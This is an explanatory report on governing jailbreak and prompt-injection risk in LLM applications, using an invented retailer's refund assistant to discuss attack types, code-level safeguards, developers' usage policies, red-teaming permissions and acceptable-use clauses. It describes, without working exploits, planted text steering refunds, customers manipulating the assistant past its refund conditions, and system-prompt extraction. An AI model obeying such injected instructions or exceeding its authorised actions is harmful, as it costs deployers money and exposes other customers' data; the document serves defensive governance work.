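# Organisational governance of jailbreak risk in LLM applications: acceptable-use rules, safety requirements and responsibilities

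## Jailbreaks, LLM applications and the parties that build and run them

A jailbreak is an input with which a user gets an AI model to do something its safeguards exist to prevent. The models concerned are large language models (LLMs), programs that companies train on very large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text, and that now answer questions, read documents and operate other software. A safeguard is any measure that prevents or limits harmful behaviour, such as training a model to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, or restricting who can use it. According to the German public broadcaster Deutschlandfunk, the word "jailbreak" first meant removing the restrictions that manufacturers had put on computers and phones, and it became widely known through Apple's iOS devices.

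An organisation that opens an LLM application to its customers or staff has to expect some of them to get past the safeguards. It can prepare by setting rules for using the application, defining testable requirements, and agreeing which company is responsible for what. These measures only work if the organisation knows the application's components and who controls each one.

### The layers of an LLM application

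In an invented example, Larkfield, an online retailer, runs a support assistant on its website. It bought the assistant from Tessel, a software supplier, which built it on a model from Orrin Labs. Tessel reaches the model through an API, an interface that lets one company's software call another's. A customer signs in and types a question about a late parcel or a broken lamp. The assistant can look up order records (name, address, goods, prices, delivery status) and issue refunds of up to 200 euros without an employee seeing the case.

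The model is the bottom layer. Orrin Labs trained it, and that work included safety training. *Why AI safety controls are not very effective*, a New York Times article of May 2026 carried by The Spokesman-Review, describes the usual procedure, in which the company shows the system thousands of requests it should not answer, and the system learns from these to recognise other forbidden requests. The method only partly works, and the training includes nothing specific to Larkfield, such as its refund terms.

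Those terms are in the system prompt, the deployer's standing instructions, which the application sends to the model with each conversation. Larkfield's system prompt limits the assistant to questions about Larkfield orders, allows refunds only for goods that arrived damaged or did not arrive, and forbids discussing any orders except the signed-in customer's. Customers do not normally see this text, but nobody should treat it as secret. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* describes how a Stanford student got Microsoft's Bing Chat to disclose its instructions.

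Organisations disagree about how much such a disclosure matters. SC Media reported that OWASP, a non-profit body that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, includes "hidden context exposure" among its ten risks for LLM applications in 2026. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, does not regard the disclosure of a system prompt as a cybersecurity risk and publishes its own system prompts. Both positions are reasonable, because the harm depends on what the deployer wrote in the prompt. If Larkfield's prompt contains only its refund terms, a leak is embarrassing at worst, but it would be more serious if the prompt also contained a password.

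The next components are the connected data and the tools, which are functions that the model can call. For example, the model produces text requesting a 45-euro refund on a certain order, and ordinary program code then issues or refuses the refund. How firm a rule is therefore depends on whether the code enforces it. Tessel wrote the 200-euro ceiling into the code of the refund tool, so a request for 201 euros fails whatever the model produces. The conditions for a refund and the rule about other customers' orders exist only in the system prompt, and the look-up tool itself will open any record.

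Classifiers are separate models that read inputs or outputs and flag or block those that break a rule. Orrin Labs runs some on all the traffic that reaches its model, and Tessel could add its own. Logs record inputs, outputs and which tools the model called. They don't block anything, but without them Larkfield would not find out about an attack. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), advises organisations to log enough to identify suspicious activity, potentially including the model's full input and output. He points out that attackers usually have to refine an attack, so a run of failed tool calls may reveal one early.

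### Jailbreak and prompt injection

Prompt injection means placing instructions in a model's input, often in a document or web page it reads, so that they override the instructions of the people running it. People often use the term interchangeably with jailbreaking, and specialists who separate the two do so in different ways. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* treats jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection in which the attacker's input makes the model disregard its safety protocols entirely. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) separates them by the attacker's aim. A jailbreaker, typically the user, wants prohibited content, while someone who injects prompts exploits the mixing of trusted and untrusted text, either directly, through the user's own messages, or indirectly, through material the system retrieves, such as web pages and emails.

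A third test, based on mechanism, comes from *SoK* (2026), a classification of prompt-injection attacks. An attack is an injection only if there are application or user instructions for it to override, however the attacker phrases it. The paper also ranks the texts that reach a model by the authority each should carry. The trainer's hard rules have absolute authority, followed by the platform provider's system prompt, the operator's prompt and the end user's messages. Retrieved documents, web pages, uploaded files and most tool output have no authority.

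Three cases at Larkfield show where the terms overlap:

- Someone uses the assistant as a free chatbot and gets it to write malicious software. This is a jailbreak, because the rule that gave way is Orrin Labs' own.
- A parcel carrier's status message, which the assistant reads while checking an order, contains planted text that steers it into a refund. This is indirect prompt injection. The customer in the conversation may know nothing about it.
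- A customer talks the assistant out of the refund conditions. This is direct prompt injection, since the customer's words override Larkfield's. It is also a jailbreak if the system prompt counts as a safeguard, and a company that relies on its system prompt has every reason to count it.

For governance, it matters who wrote the text the application reads. Larkfield can set rules for a customer who types a message and can close that customer's account. It has no such control over a stranger who planted text in a page or a file, so there it has to rely on how Tessel built the application.

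### Content, business rules and actions

Kumari's *Explained*, an article for the Indian newspaper Business Standard, reports that Microsoft advises judging an incident by its consequences, such as unauthorised access or an automated action, rather than by the jailbreak technique. These consequences fall into three kinds, which call for different defences.

Forbidden content is text that the model developer's rules or the law prohibit, such as working malware. Model developers aim most of their safeguards at preventing it. It mainly harms outsiders, though the text appeared under Larkfield's name on its website.

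An assistant breaks a business rule when it departs from what the deployer has decided for itself. For example, it may promise a discount that does not exist, or confirm a return period of 60 days when the terms allow 30. Such a statement need not be illegal, and it could be correct at another shop, so the model developer's safeguards are unlikely to catch it. The classifiers that Anthropic built against cyberattacks on its Fable 5 model, for example, do not cover fraud and scams, although the company runs separate classifiers for some of the topics they leave out. A classifier at Orrin Labs has no access to Larkfield's terms, so it could not tell a correct promise from a false one.

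An unauthorised action is one that the application takes without approval from anyone entitled to give it. For example, the assistant might refund a lamp that arrived intact, or open another customer's record and read out the address. David C's rule for estimating the damage is to assume the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to the tools. At Larkfield, that includes collecting repeated refunds, because the code caps each refund at 200 euros but does not cap the total. A customer with ten past orders could in principle collect 2,000 euros. OWASP (2026) ranks "excessive agency", the risk of giving an LLM system too much power to act, third in its list, behind prompt injection and the disclosure of sensitive information. It bases the list on research into thousands of real-world security incidents.

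Larkfield's customers have far more reason to seek refunds than malware. The people most likely to test the assistant's limits are therefore ordinary shoppers with some patience, trying to get it to break a business rule or issue an unauthorised refund.

### Who can change what

An LLM application involves four parties. The model developer (Orrin Labs) trains and supplies the model. The application builder (Tessel) builds a product on it. The deployer (Larkfield) puts the application into use under its own authority, and the end user is the person who uses it. One company can fill several of these roles. If Larkfield had written the assistant itself, it would be both builder and deployer. Other schemes divide the roles differently. The European standard for AI security, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), assigns responsibilities to developers,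 system operators and data custodians, according to the summary in arc42's *ETSI EN 304 223*. EU law has its own definitions of "provider" and "deployer".

| Layer | In Larkfield's assistant | Who can change it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model and safety training | Orrin Labs' model | Orrin Labs |
| Developer's classifiers and account monitoring | Checks on all API traffic | Orrin Labs |
| System prompt | Refund conditions, limits on topics and records | Tessel writes it, Larkfield decides the content |
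| Tools and their limits | Order look-up, refunds up to 200 euros | Tessel in code, Larkfield by setting the amount |
| Connected data | Order records | Larkfield |
| Logs | Conversations and tool calls | Tessel keeps them, Larkfield can ask for them |

The end user controls none of these layers and contributes only messages and files, but this is enough to cause trouble because the messages reach the model together with everything else.

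The deployer has less control than the table may suggest, because others can change the layers beneath it without its consent. On 12 June 2026 the US government applied export controls to Fable 5, after a report that researchers at Amazon had bypassed its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company could not verify its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everybody. Access returned on 1 July with a new classifier that flagged harmless requests more often in routine coding work and passed blocked requests to a different model. A business with a product on Fable 5 would have lost the model for more than two weeks and then found that it behaved a little differently, even if none of the business's own users had attempted the jailbreak.

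Running an openly downloadable model avoids that dependence, but anyone can modify such a model, including by removing its guardrails, according to The Spokesman-Review's article. A deployer that hosts one itself also becomes responsible for the layers that Orrin Labs handles in the example, and no developer monitors the traffic for misuse.

### Why no safeguard is complete

The technology journalist Eva Wolfangel told Deutschlandfunk that a chatbot receives both its rules and the user's words simply as text, and has to weigh each time which seems more plausible or more important.

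David C makes the point by comparing prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone enters database commands into, for example, a field on a web page. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which ensure that the database never interprets the user's entry as a command. An LLM has no equivalent safeguard because it has no separate category for instructions and only predicts what text comes next. Training a model to prioritise instructions, or marking which passages are data, makes a successful attack less likely. He thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully mitigate prompt injection.

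A second argument comes from *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS. A model learns from examples which requests to refuse, and no model generalises perfectly from its examples, so some requests it should refuse will always get through. The paper concludes that all models are vulnerable in principle.

Anthropic, which develops AI models, wrote on 30 June 2026 that it is "probably impossible" to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks, and that it expects people to find some in its own. Matt Fredrikson, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, said in a Spokesman-Review article that "determined individuals can bypass" guardrails, "sometimes without significant effort". Fredrikson also runs a company that sells AI security, so he has some interest in making this claim. Anthropic's admission is stronger evidence because it goes against the company's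 own interest.

Safeguards are still useful. CNAS holds that developers can harden their defences enough to keep successful attacks to a minimum. The practical measure of a defence is how much it costs to bypass. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, compares four leading models by the cost of reliably jailbreaking each. But hardening can also block legitimate requests. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests it knows are probably harmless, because a wider margin catches more of the dangerous ones. A retailer that copied this approach would turn away customers with genuine complaints.

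The firmer protections lie outside the model. David C recommends safeguards in ordinary code that constrain what the system can do, and cites a principle from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when an LLM processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. Tessel can easily apply this to the order records by changing the look-up tool so that it opens only the signed-in customer's orders. The rule then no longer depends only on the sentence in the system prompt.

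Refunds are harder because no customer has the right to grant himself one. A strict reading of the principle would take the refund tool away from the assistant or require an employee to approve each payment, which Kumari advises for sensitive tasks. Larkfield bought the assistant to avoid that. If it keeps automatic refunds, it keeps a risk that no classifier will remove. Engineers cannot decide alone how much loss is tolerable, what customers may try, how often to test the assistant, or who pays when it fails. David C advises that if a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for an LLM.

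## What model developers' usage policies forbid and require

If Larkfield goes ahead with its assistant, it must follow the rules of Orrin Labs, a company it may never have dealt with directly. Most large model developers have a usage policy, which sets binding rules on what people may use their models for. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, explains that developers make these rules binding by including them in their terms of service or the model's licence. A model card, in which a developer describes a model and its intended uses, is not binding in this way. Developers also write rules for how the model itself should behave, which overlap with the usage policy because developers train their models to refuse many of the requests they forbid users to make.

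Orrin Labs is fictional, but OpenAI and Anthropic both published new usage policies in October 2026, and either policy could easily apply to a real deployer.

### Bans on getting past the safeguards

The "Protect people" list in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), effective 20 November 2026, prohibits "unsolicited safety testing" and "circumventing our safeguards", among entries that range from threats and weapons to gambling. OpenAI defines neither term. Both already appeared in the policies as printed on 3 October 2025, and the 2026 revision dealt mainly with other matters, such as the use of OpenAI's models to train competing ones.

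It also introduced a rule that companies need OpenAI's review and consent before running a service that gives others direct access to OpenAI's models. Applications that only use the models to power their own features are exempt, so a supplier like Tessel could sell a shop assistant without this approval.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* is much longer and has three tiers. The Universal Usage Standards are prohibitions that apply to everyone. The High-risk Use Case Requirements apply where the model's output could affect someone's health, legal rights, finances or livelihood, or where the model controls dangerous equipment. The Additional Use Case Guidelines cover consumer chatbots, products for minors, AI agents and software in Anthropic's directories. According to Anthropic's accompanying post, *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), most of the changes clarify existing rules, and the new policy takes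 effect on 12 November.

Anthropic's ban on jailbreaking is in the universal tier, under the heading "Do Not Abuse Our Platform", next to bans on stolen payment cards and on returning under a new account after a ban. Users may not intentionally bypass the guardrails in Anthropic's products "without prior authorization from Anthropic", for example by jailbreaking or prompt injection. This is less strict than OpenAI's wording because it does not cover accidental bypasses and allows intentional ones with permission. Anthropic adds that triggering one of its automatic blocks does not by itself indicate a violation.

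Both companies are protecting their own safeguards. If a shopper persuades Larkfield's assistant to refund a lamp that arrived intact, Orrin Labs' safeguards have not failed, so a ban on circumventing them may not apply. Other Anthropic clauses could apply to this shopper, because they forbid using its models for fraud or to get around the guardrails or terms of other platforms and services. It is debatable whether a retailer's system prompt counts as such a guardrail. The developer would probably never notice such a case, and Larkfield needs its own rules for customers whatever the developer's policy contains.

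### How far developers' rules differ

Two studies have compared policies across companies. Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, collected the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI in November 2025. They listed each clause in Anthropic's terms, which were the most detailed, then checked the other four companies' terms against the list and added any clauses it lacked. They grouped the clauses into 15 categories. Anthropic had terms in all 15, OpenAI in 13, Google in 10, DeepSeek in 8 and xAI in 7.

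These counts are somewhat biased towards Anthropic and OpenAI, because the researchers took the categories from those two companies' own headings. They also show only whether a company mentions a subject. Google, for example, has terms in ten categories but, as the researchers note, only a few specific clauses in each. The more useful result for jailbreaks is that all five companies have terms on illegal activity, violence, child safety and abuse of the platform, and the platform terms often include a ban on breaching guardrails.

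Klyman covered more companies at an earlier date, gathering the policies of 30 developers as they stood in April 2024. Twelve of them released the weights of their main model, the numbers produced by training, so that anyone could download and run it. He read each policy line by line, listed the 127 distinct uses that at least one of them prohibited, and marked which policies explicitly included each use. Anthropic's policy included 69, OpenAI's 46, and that of the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi only 6. A short list does not necessarily mean a lax policy, however, because all 30 developers prohibited content that breaks the law.

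The entries below cover the policies of four other large developers. The entry on Google comes from Davidson and colleagues and the rest from Klyman.

| Developer | Where its rules stand | What they contain | Date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google | A general policy on generative AI, plus separate terms for the Gemini API and for Google's APIs at large | Broad clauses, including platform abuse and high-risk uses | November 2025 |
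| Microsoft | The open-source MIT licence, for its downloadable Phi-2 model | No use restrictions | April 2024 |
| Meta | The licence of its downloadable Llama 2 model | 44 prohibited uses, and a duty to indemnify Meta against claims | April 2024 |
| Mistral | Terms for its API and its chat service | 38 prohibited uses, none of them attached to the downloadable Mixtral 8x7B | April 2024 |

The 2024 entries describe the terms as they stood that year, and such terms change quickly, so a deployer should read the licence of the exact model it uses. Klyman recorded, for example, that in July 2024 Meta changed its licence to let users train other models on the output of Llama 3.1.

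The rules also depend on where a deployer buys the model, because cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google resell other developers' models and have their own acceptable-use policies, which differ in places from the developers'. Klyman compared policies across 127 categories, counting two policies as agreeing on a category if both prohibit the use or neither mentions it. Anthropic's policy agreed with that of each of six other developers whose models Amazon's cloud offers, including Meta and Mistral, in less than 60% of categories. A supplier that keeps a second developer's model in reserve, in case the first becomes unavailable as Fable 5 did in June 2026, therefore has to satisfy two policies.

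Many of these differences matter little to a retailer because they concern subjects, such as weapons and political campaigning, that a shop assistant has no reason to discuss. The differences that would affect Larkfield are in the duties that come with selling to the public.

### Duties that fall on the deployer

The changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* shows that developers who built on its models once had to wait for approval. OpenAI lifted that requirement in October 2022, and about two weeks later it stopped asking them to register their applications, relying instead on automated and manual monitoring. The 2026 approval rules for intermediaries and for national security and law enforcement uses bring back advance review for a small group. OpenAI would not review a shop assistant before it opened to customers, so the builder and the deployer have to check for themselves whether it complies.

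The most demanding duty is human review. OpenAI forbids automating high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without it. An action is high-stakes if it materially affects a person's rights, safety, access to essential services or other consequential interests, and the twelve areas OpenAI lists as examples include "financial activities and credit". Denying a customer credit for a new kitchen would count as high-stakes, but a 45-euro refund hardly would, although it is a transaction.

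Anthropic's more detailed policy requires a qualified person to review a high-risk recommendation before anyone relies on it or acts on it. The reviewer must have the training or experience to judge the output, a licence where the law requires one, and the authority to change the recommendation. The person concerned must also be told that AI was involved. Anthropic defines eleven high-risk areas, and its entries for finance cover advice on investments and personal taxes. Refunds for broken lamps are not on the list, but Larkfield would fall under the requirements if it used the same model to set its warehouse workers' shifts, because employment is a high-risk area. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) limited these requirements to output that reaches consumers, but the 2026 text applies them to anyone who uses the company's products to make a high-risk recommendation.

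Where the law permits, Anthropic waives human review for certain decisions that wholly favour the individual, such as paying an insurance claim. This is sensible if the aim is to protect individuals, but an attacker who jailbreaks the assistant would want exactly these decisions. An insurer could follow the policy fully and still let the assistant pay false claims. The requirements protect the people the model makes decisions about, so the deployer is responsible for preventing its own financial losses.

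Anthropic's rule for dangerous machinery is a better example to follow for that. Limits on things like speed, force or dose must be built into the equipment or into a controller that works independently of the model's output. Tessel's 200-euro ceiling in the refund tool's code applies the same idea to money, although Anthropic does not require it in that case.

Anthropic requires every public-facing chatbot or agent to tell people that they are dealing with an AI, at least at the start of each session or in the interface. OpenAI's usage policies contain no such general rule, but they forbid deceit, impersonation and implying that the AI holds professional credentials.

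The rules on responsibility for end users bear most directly on jailbreaks. Anthropic counts the end users of products built on Claude as users under its policy, so the policy binds them too. Because a deployer need not reveal which model it uses, customers can be bound by a policy without being able to find out which company wrote it, and they are unlikely to follow it. Davidson and colleagues point out that people rarely read terms even for services they know they are using.

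In practice, the business is likely to face the consequences first. Marks & Clerk's *Be Nice To Claude* (2026), a commentary by a British law firm, warns that a company with a customer-facing chatbot built on Claude may be exposed to risk from its own users' behaviour. The firm advises such companies to check whether their terms of use cover conduct that could put them in breach of Anthropic's policy. Anthropic explicitly holds whoever builds or deploys an agent responsible for its compliance, including the actions it takes through tools and connected systems. At Larkfield, that would include every refund the assistant handles and every record it opens.

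Neither company explicitly requires deployers to monitor conversations. OpenAI offers them moderation tools and guidance to help them support their end users. But a deployer could hardly take responsibility for what its assistant does without keeping and reviewing logs, so that responsibility includes monitoring in practice.

### How developers enforce their rules

Enforcement starts with automated detection, which OpenAI describes in *Our commitment to community safety*. The document also lists attempts to circumvent safeguards among the things OpenAI's rules may prohibit. Breaking OpenAI's policy can lead to loss of access or other, unspecified penalties. OpenAI also reserves the right to withhold access where it reasonably believes this is necessary to protect its service or anyone else, and users can appeal.

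Anthropic's Safeguards Team runs detection and monitoring. On suspicion alone, it may warn a user or throttle (slow down or cap requests), limit, suspend or close their account. Real-time safeguards can also block individual outputs.

Account bans, the largest penalty, are common. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025 (Anthropic, 2026), about twice the 690,000 it reported for the first half of that year (Anthropic, 2025). In the second half, users filed 52,000 appeals and the company reversed 1,700 bans, about 3% of the appeals. The low figure could mean that most bans were correct or that appeals seldom succeed, and these numbers are not enough to tell which. They also cover every kind of violation, including use from unsupported countries, so they don't show how many people lost an account for jailbreaking.

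Even so, this is more than developers used to publish. In 2024 Klyman found little public information on enforcement. He cited the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which assesses how much developers disclose. Of 14 developers, 10 had given some outline of how they enforced their policies, 8 had disclosed whether users could appeal, and 7 had disclosed whether they gave reasons when they acted. Google had disclosed that it had taken no enforcement action under its generative AI policy. Klyman suspected that some companies published policies partly as public relations, since an unenforced policy costs them nothing.

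A deployer has the opposite worry, that the developer will enforce the policy against the wrong party. Tessel's API account carries the traffic of every shop that buys its assistant. If one of Larkfield's customers repeatedly tries to extract malware, Orrin Labs sees the attempts coming from Tessel. It might throttle or suspend Tessel's account, and dozens of unrelated shops would lose their assistants. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic specifies in its policy when an end user's misconduct counts against the account holder. Tessel can tie each conversation to a signed-in customer, so that it can show who was responsible and block that person. It should also find out in advance whom to call at Orrin Labs.

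### Testing one's own application

Larkfield should red-team the assistant before opening it to the public, to find out whether customers can talk it into breaking its rules. Red-teamers make authorised attempts to get a system to break its rules, so they do more or less what the usage policy forbids.

Anthropic settles part of the problem. Its ban on compromising computer systems does not cover security testing on systems that the tester owns or operates, testing with the owner's authorisation, or testing within an authorised bug bounty, a programme that rewards outsiders for reporting flaws. But Anthropic attached this exception to the section on computer systems only. The ban on jailbreaking is in another section and has its own condition, which is Anthropic's prior authorisation. Suppose Orrin Labs had copied this wording, and Larkfield planned these tests:

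- Testers claim a refund for a lamp that arrived intact. The rule at risk is Larkfield's, and the refund tool belongs to Larkfield and Tessel. If Tessel agrees, this looks permitted.
- Testers try to open another customer's order record. This also looks permitted, provided that the customers are invented. With real names and addresses, the testers could run into the clauses on private information.
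- Testers try to get the assistant to write malicious software. They would be attacking Orrin Labs' own guardrails, and they need its authorisation.

The distinction is harder to draw in live traffic. Testers may use the same kind of manipulation to get a refund as others use to obtain malware, and an automated detector at Orrin Labs cannot identify which users work for the shop. It is therefore worth getting permission for the whole exercise, including the parts that probably don't need it.

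OpenAI's wording gives deployers less guidance. It forbids testing only if it is "unsolicited", but doesn't make clear who must request the test. If a request from the application's owner is enough, Larkfield can commission any test it likes. If the request must come from OpenAI, which seems the more natural reading in a list of things people may not do with OpenAI's services, Larkfield needs its consent. OpenAI does allow customers to use its models for "model evaluation and benchmarking", but this permission appears in the passage about training other models and applies only within the limits set there. It is therefore weak support for trying to break the safeguards, which a separate entry bans outright.

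I have found no sign that OpenAI means to stop a retailer from checking its own refund assistant, and it would be strange if it did.

The wording leaves the matter open, though, so a deployer that relies on its own reading takes a legal risk. OpenAI grants some partners exceptions case by case, based on the partner, the proposed use, the safeguards and the partner's commitments. It may ask for written terms, and the exception covers only the approved use.

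Under either policy, Larkfield's safest course is to ask, through Tessel, for written permission that names the account, the dates and the kinds of output the testers will try to obtain. Using a separate account for the tests keeps a suspension from shutting down the live shops. Larkfield should also tell the developer about that account, because Anthropic forbids opening several accounts to avoid detection.

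### Protection for researchers

Outside researchers have a harder time, since they own neither the application nor the model. Many want a safe harbour, a developer's promise not to ban or sue people who test its systems in good faith and keep to stated conditions. Klyman cites a finding that none of seven major developers gave researchers a comprehensive exemption from their usage policies. Over 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking companies not to enforce their policies disproportionately against such work. Klyman argues that the threat of losing an account discourages adversarial testing even when the developer never carries out the threat.

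Davidson and colleagues similarly concluded that the terms of November 2025 would prohibit work on breaching guardrails, whether or not it was red-teaming. That conclusion is too strong for Anthropic's 2026 policy, under which researchers can ask for authorisation. But the policy gives no criteria or deadline for an answer, so the protection depends on the company's goodwill. Anthropic also runs verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences, through which approved users can work with adjusted safeguards. These help security specialists whose legitimate questions are repeatedly blocked, but they do not give general permission to jailbreak.

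Davidson and colleagues propose a standard "Research Use" addendum to developers' terms, modelled on academic licences for software and datasets. It would explicitly permit genuine research, including on sensitive topics, under ethical oversight. This would help universities, but Larkfield would still have to ask for permission because, as a retailer, it has no ethics board and is not doing research in that sense.

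### Once anyone can download the model

Much of this changes if Larkfield runs a downloadable model on its own servers. The developer then has no account to throttle or suspend. Its legal position is also weak because, as Klyman explains, licences with use restrictions are a type of copyright licence, and it is unclear whether copyright covers a model's weights at all. Some legal scholars also doubt that a developer could sue someone who received the model from another user. This gives testers some freedom, and some developers deliberately leave out use restrictions to avoid deterring safety research.

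A policy can still influence companies that face legal risk. Klyman expects business users to comply for that reason, and thinks most individuals have no interest in forbidden content anyway. A licence can apply the same rules to many models, as Meta's Llama 2 licence did for more than 3,000 on the sharing platform Hugging Face. It can also shift costs to users, as Meta's indemnity clause does by making them responsible for third-party claims arising from the model's use.

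A developer's usage policy also gives a deployer a rough idea of where the model will refuse. Meta's list of the risks it trained Llama 2 to avoid corresponds to the uses its policy prohibits. Klyman adds that developers put less work into refusals for uses that few policies restrict.

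## What an organisation's own acceptable-use rules should say

No developer's policy will cover when Larkfield's customers can get a refund, so Larkfield has to settle that in its own acceptable-use rules, which cover its customers, its staff and anyone who tests the assistant. Large retailers already write such rules. Walmart's terms of use of May 2026 forbid customers from trying to "break" or "trick" its AI features into disregarding safeguards, according to *Prohibition on Circumventing AI Safeguards* (2026) by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms.

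In its Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1), a catalogue of suggested actions, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) advises organisations to have transparent acceptable-use policies that address illegal use. It also recommends a policy for each kind of interface, such as a chatbot, with criteria for the queries the application should refuse. The policies should cover contractors, consultants and other third-party personnel. NIST separately recommends terms of use, and feedback channels with instructions on any means of recourse.

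Each of these entries is one sentence long and gives no sample wording, and none covers jailbreaks. NIST treats prompt injection as an information-security risk and labels every suggested action with the risks it addresses, but none of the entries on acceptable use has the information-security label. An organisation could follow all of them and still have no rule against jailbreaking an assistant.

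### Who needs to know what

Few customers will read a long document, so the chat window should give the essentials in a few sentences. Customers need to know that they are talking to an AI, that it can look up their orders and refund damaged or missing goods, that Larkfield keeps the conversation, and how to reach an employee. The full rules can go in the terms that customers accept when opening an account, with a link from the chat window.

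Employees who take over conversations need instructions that customers never see, such as what to do when a customer presents a promise the assistant should not have made. The instructions should also tell them not to try to jailbreak the live assistant out of curiosity. Other rules apply to employees' own use of AI tools. *Chat First, Worry Later* (2026), a survey about using ChatGPT at work, asked participants which rules their employers had set. The options included limiting use to certain departments, requiring training first, allowing only documents up to a set level of confidentiality, and restricting what staff share outside. The survey compared 103 participants whose organisations had a policy with 121 whose organisations did not. The sample may not be typical, but many employees evidently have no rule to follow.

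Builders and testers include Tessel's programmers and any specialists Larkfield hires. They need the exact refund conditions, the name of the person who may approve a change to the system prompt, and written permission for what they test. Larkfield can keep some of this internal, since a published list of fraud checks would help dishonest shoppers. But it cannot fairly punish customers under a rule they had no chance to read.

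### Purposes, content, scope and data

Writer's *Acceptable use policy* is a useful example because it is short and complete. Writer sells a generative AI platform to individuals and businesses. The policy starts with principles (obey the law, do no harm, respect the safety measures), then lists many prohibited uses, and ends with extra duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit.

The list is long because Writer's customers can build almost anything. TechTarget's *Business vs. provider* explains that such agreements usually focus on what customers may not do, because that list is shorter. For a shop assistant, the list of permitted purposes is shorter, so Larkfield can begin with those: questions about the customer's own orders, and refund requests for goods that arrived damaged or did not arrive.

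Larkfield has to carry over Orrin Labs' prohibitions on content, but it can link to the full policy and name only what a shopper might plausibly try. Walmart covers this in one sentence, which prohibits using its AI features to produce violent, abusive or deceptive content or to cause other harm, according to ConductAtlas. Larkfield then adds the prohibitions its own trade requires. Writer, for instance, forbids legal, medical or financial advice unless a qualified professional reviews it. A retailer that sells lamps might forbid the assistant to judge whether a lamp is safe in a bathroom, and forbid customers to use it to write fake product reviews.

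The rules should treat requests outside the assistant's scope more leniently. A customer who asks for a soup recipe has done nothing wrong, and the assistant can simply decline. If every such request were a violation, Larkfield's records would fill up with entries about harmless customers, and the few customers of concern would be harder to find.

Rules on data often prohibit too much. Envolve, which supplies chatbots to retailers, tells shoppers in its *Terms & Conditions for End-Users (Consumers)* not to "request or provide sensitive or confidential information". A shopper with a missing parcel may have to give a home address, which many people would call sensitive. Larkfield would do better to list the data it does not want: card numbers, passwords, identity documents and details about other people's health.

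For a rule on other customers' data, the wording in Inflection AI's *Shopify Merchant Agreement* is a better model. It prohibits inputs "intended to prompt" the service to reveal personal information, so a customer who mistypes an order number and sees a stranger's address has not broken the rule.

### The refund rule

The clause on actions sets out what the assistant may do without an employee. A first draft might read:

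> The assistant may issue refunds of up to 200 euros where appropriate. Customers must not abuse the refund function.

Two managers at Larkfield could read the same conversation and disagree about whether anyone broke this rule. One might think a refund appropriate for a parcel that came four days late, and the other might not. Even the condition in the system prompt, that the goods arrived damaged, is a fact that nobody at Larkfield witnessed. A better rule refers to things that the company can look up:

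> The assistant may refund an item without an employee's approval only if:
>
> 1. the signed-in customer bought the item and has not already had a refund for it;
> 2. either the carrier's record shows no delivery seven days after the promised date, or the customer reported damage within 14 days of delivery and sent a photograph that shows it;
> 3. the refund does not exceed what the customer paid for the item;
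> 4. the customer's automatic refunds over the past 90 days, including this one, total no more than 200 euros.
>
> In every other case, the assistant passes the request to an employee and makes no promise about the outcome.

Given the conversation and the order record, the two managers should now agree in nearly every case, though they could still differ over a faint scratch in a photograph. The fourth condition also stops a customer from collecting repeated refunds, provided that Tessel puts the total into the refund tool's code.

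Customers need a separate sentence: "Do not claim that an item arrived damaged or never arrived if you know that this is untrue." Separating the two rules matters because the assistant can break its rule when the customer has done nothing wrong, and the other way round. Take a 45-euro refund for an intact lamp:

- The customer sends a photograph of somebody else's broken lamp. The assistant kept to its conditions and the customer lied.
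- The customer asks once, politely, for an exception, and the assistant pays without a photograph. The assistant broke its rule, and the customer only asked.
- The customer sets out to manipulate the assistant into dropping the photograph condition, and succeeds. The assistant broke its rule and the customer broke the ban on bypassing safeguards.

Retailers also try to limit the effect of what an assistant tells people. Walmart's terms, as recorded by ConductAtlas, state that a price from its AI features is not an offer to sell at that price. Such a disclaimer may not be enough. *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, a legal commentary, argues that US courts should hold businesses to their chatbots' promises under apparent authority, a doctrine that binds a business to the acts of those it presents as speaking for it. Larkfield therefore has good reason to include "makes no promise" in the assistant's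 own rule as well as a disclaimer in the customers' terms.

### The bypass clause

Two of Writer's rules ban bypassing its safeguards. Under its principles, customers must not "circumvent or seek to circumvent" the safety measures without specific written permission. Under its list of prohibited uses, they must not "jailbreak" or override the safety features, with no exception for permission. Read literally, the second rule forbids testing that Writer has approved in writing. Writer is unlikely to intend this, and an organisation can avoid the conflict by stating the rule only once.

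Walmart's version has a different gap. Its ban covers "safeguards or other features or messages aimed to protect the public". If "aimed to protect the public" also describes "safeguards", a shopper who tricks the assistant into giving an undeserved refund has not broken the rule, because a refund condition protects the retailer.

The harder choice is whether a violation should depend on what the user intended. OpenAI's and Anthropic's bans differ on this point, but intent can mean two things. A user may intend to get past a safeguard, which is what Anthropic's wording requires, or may also intend to do harm by it. The difference decides several ordinary cases:

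| Case | Strict wording | Intent to bypass | Intent to harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A curious customer gets the assistant to insult Larkfield, for fun | Violation | Violation | No violation |
| A customer's confused complaint happens to produce a refund outside the rule | Violation | No violation | No violation |
| A security researcher gets the assistant to open a test account's record, then reports it | Violation | Violation | No violation |

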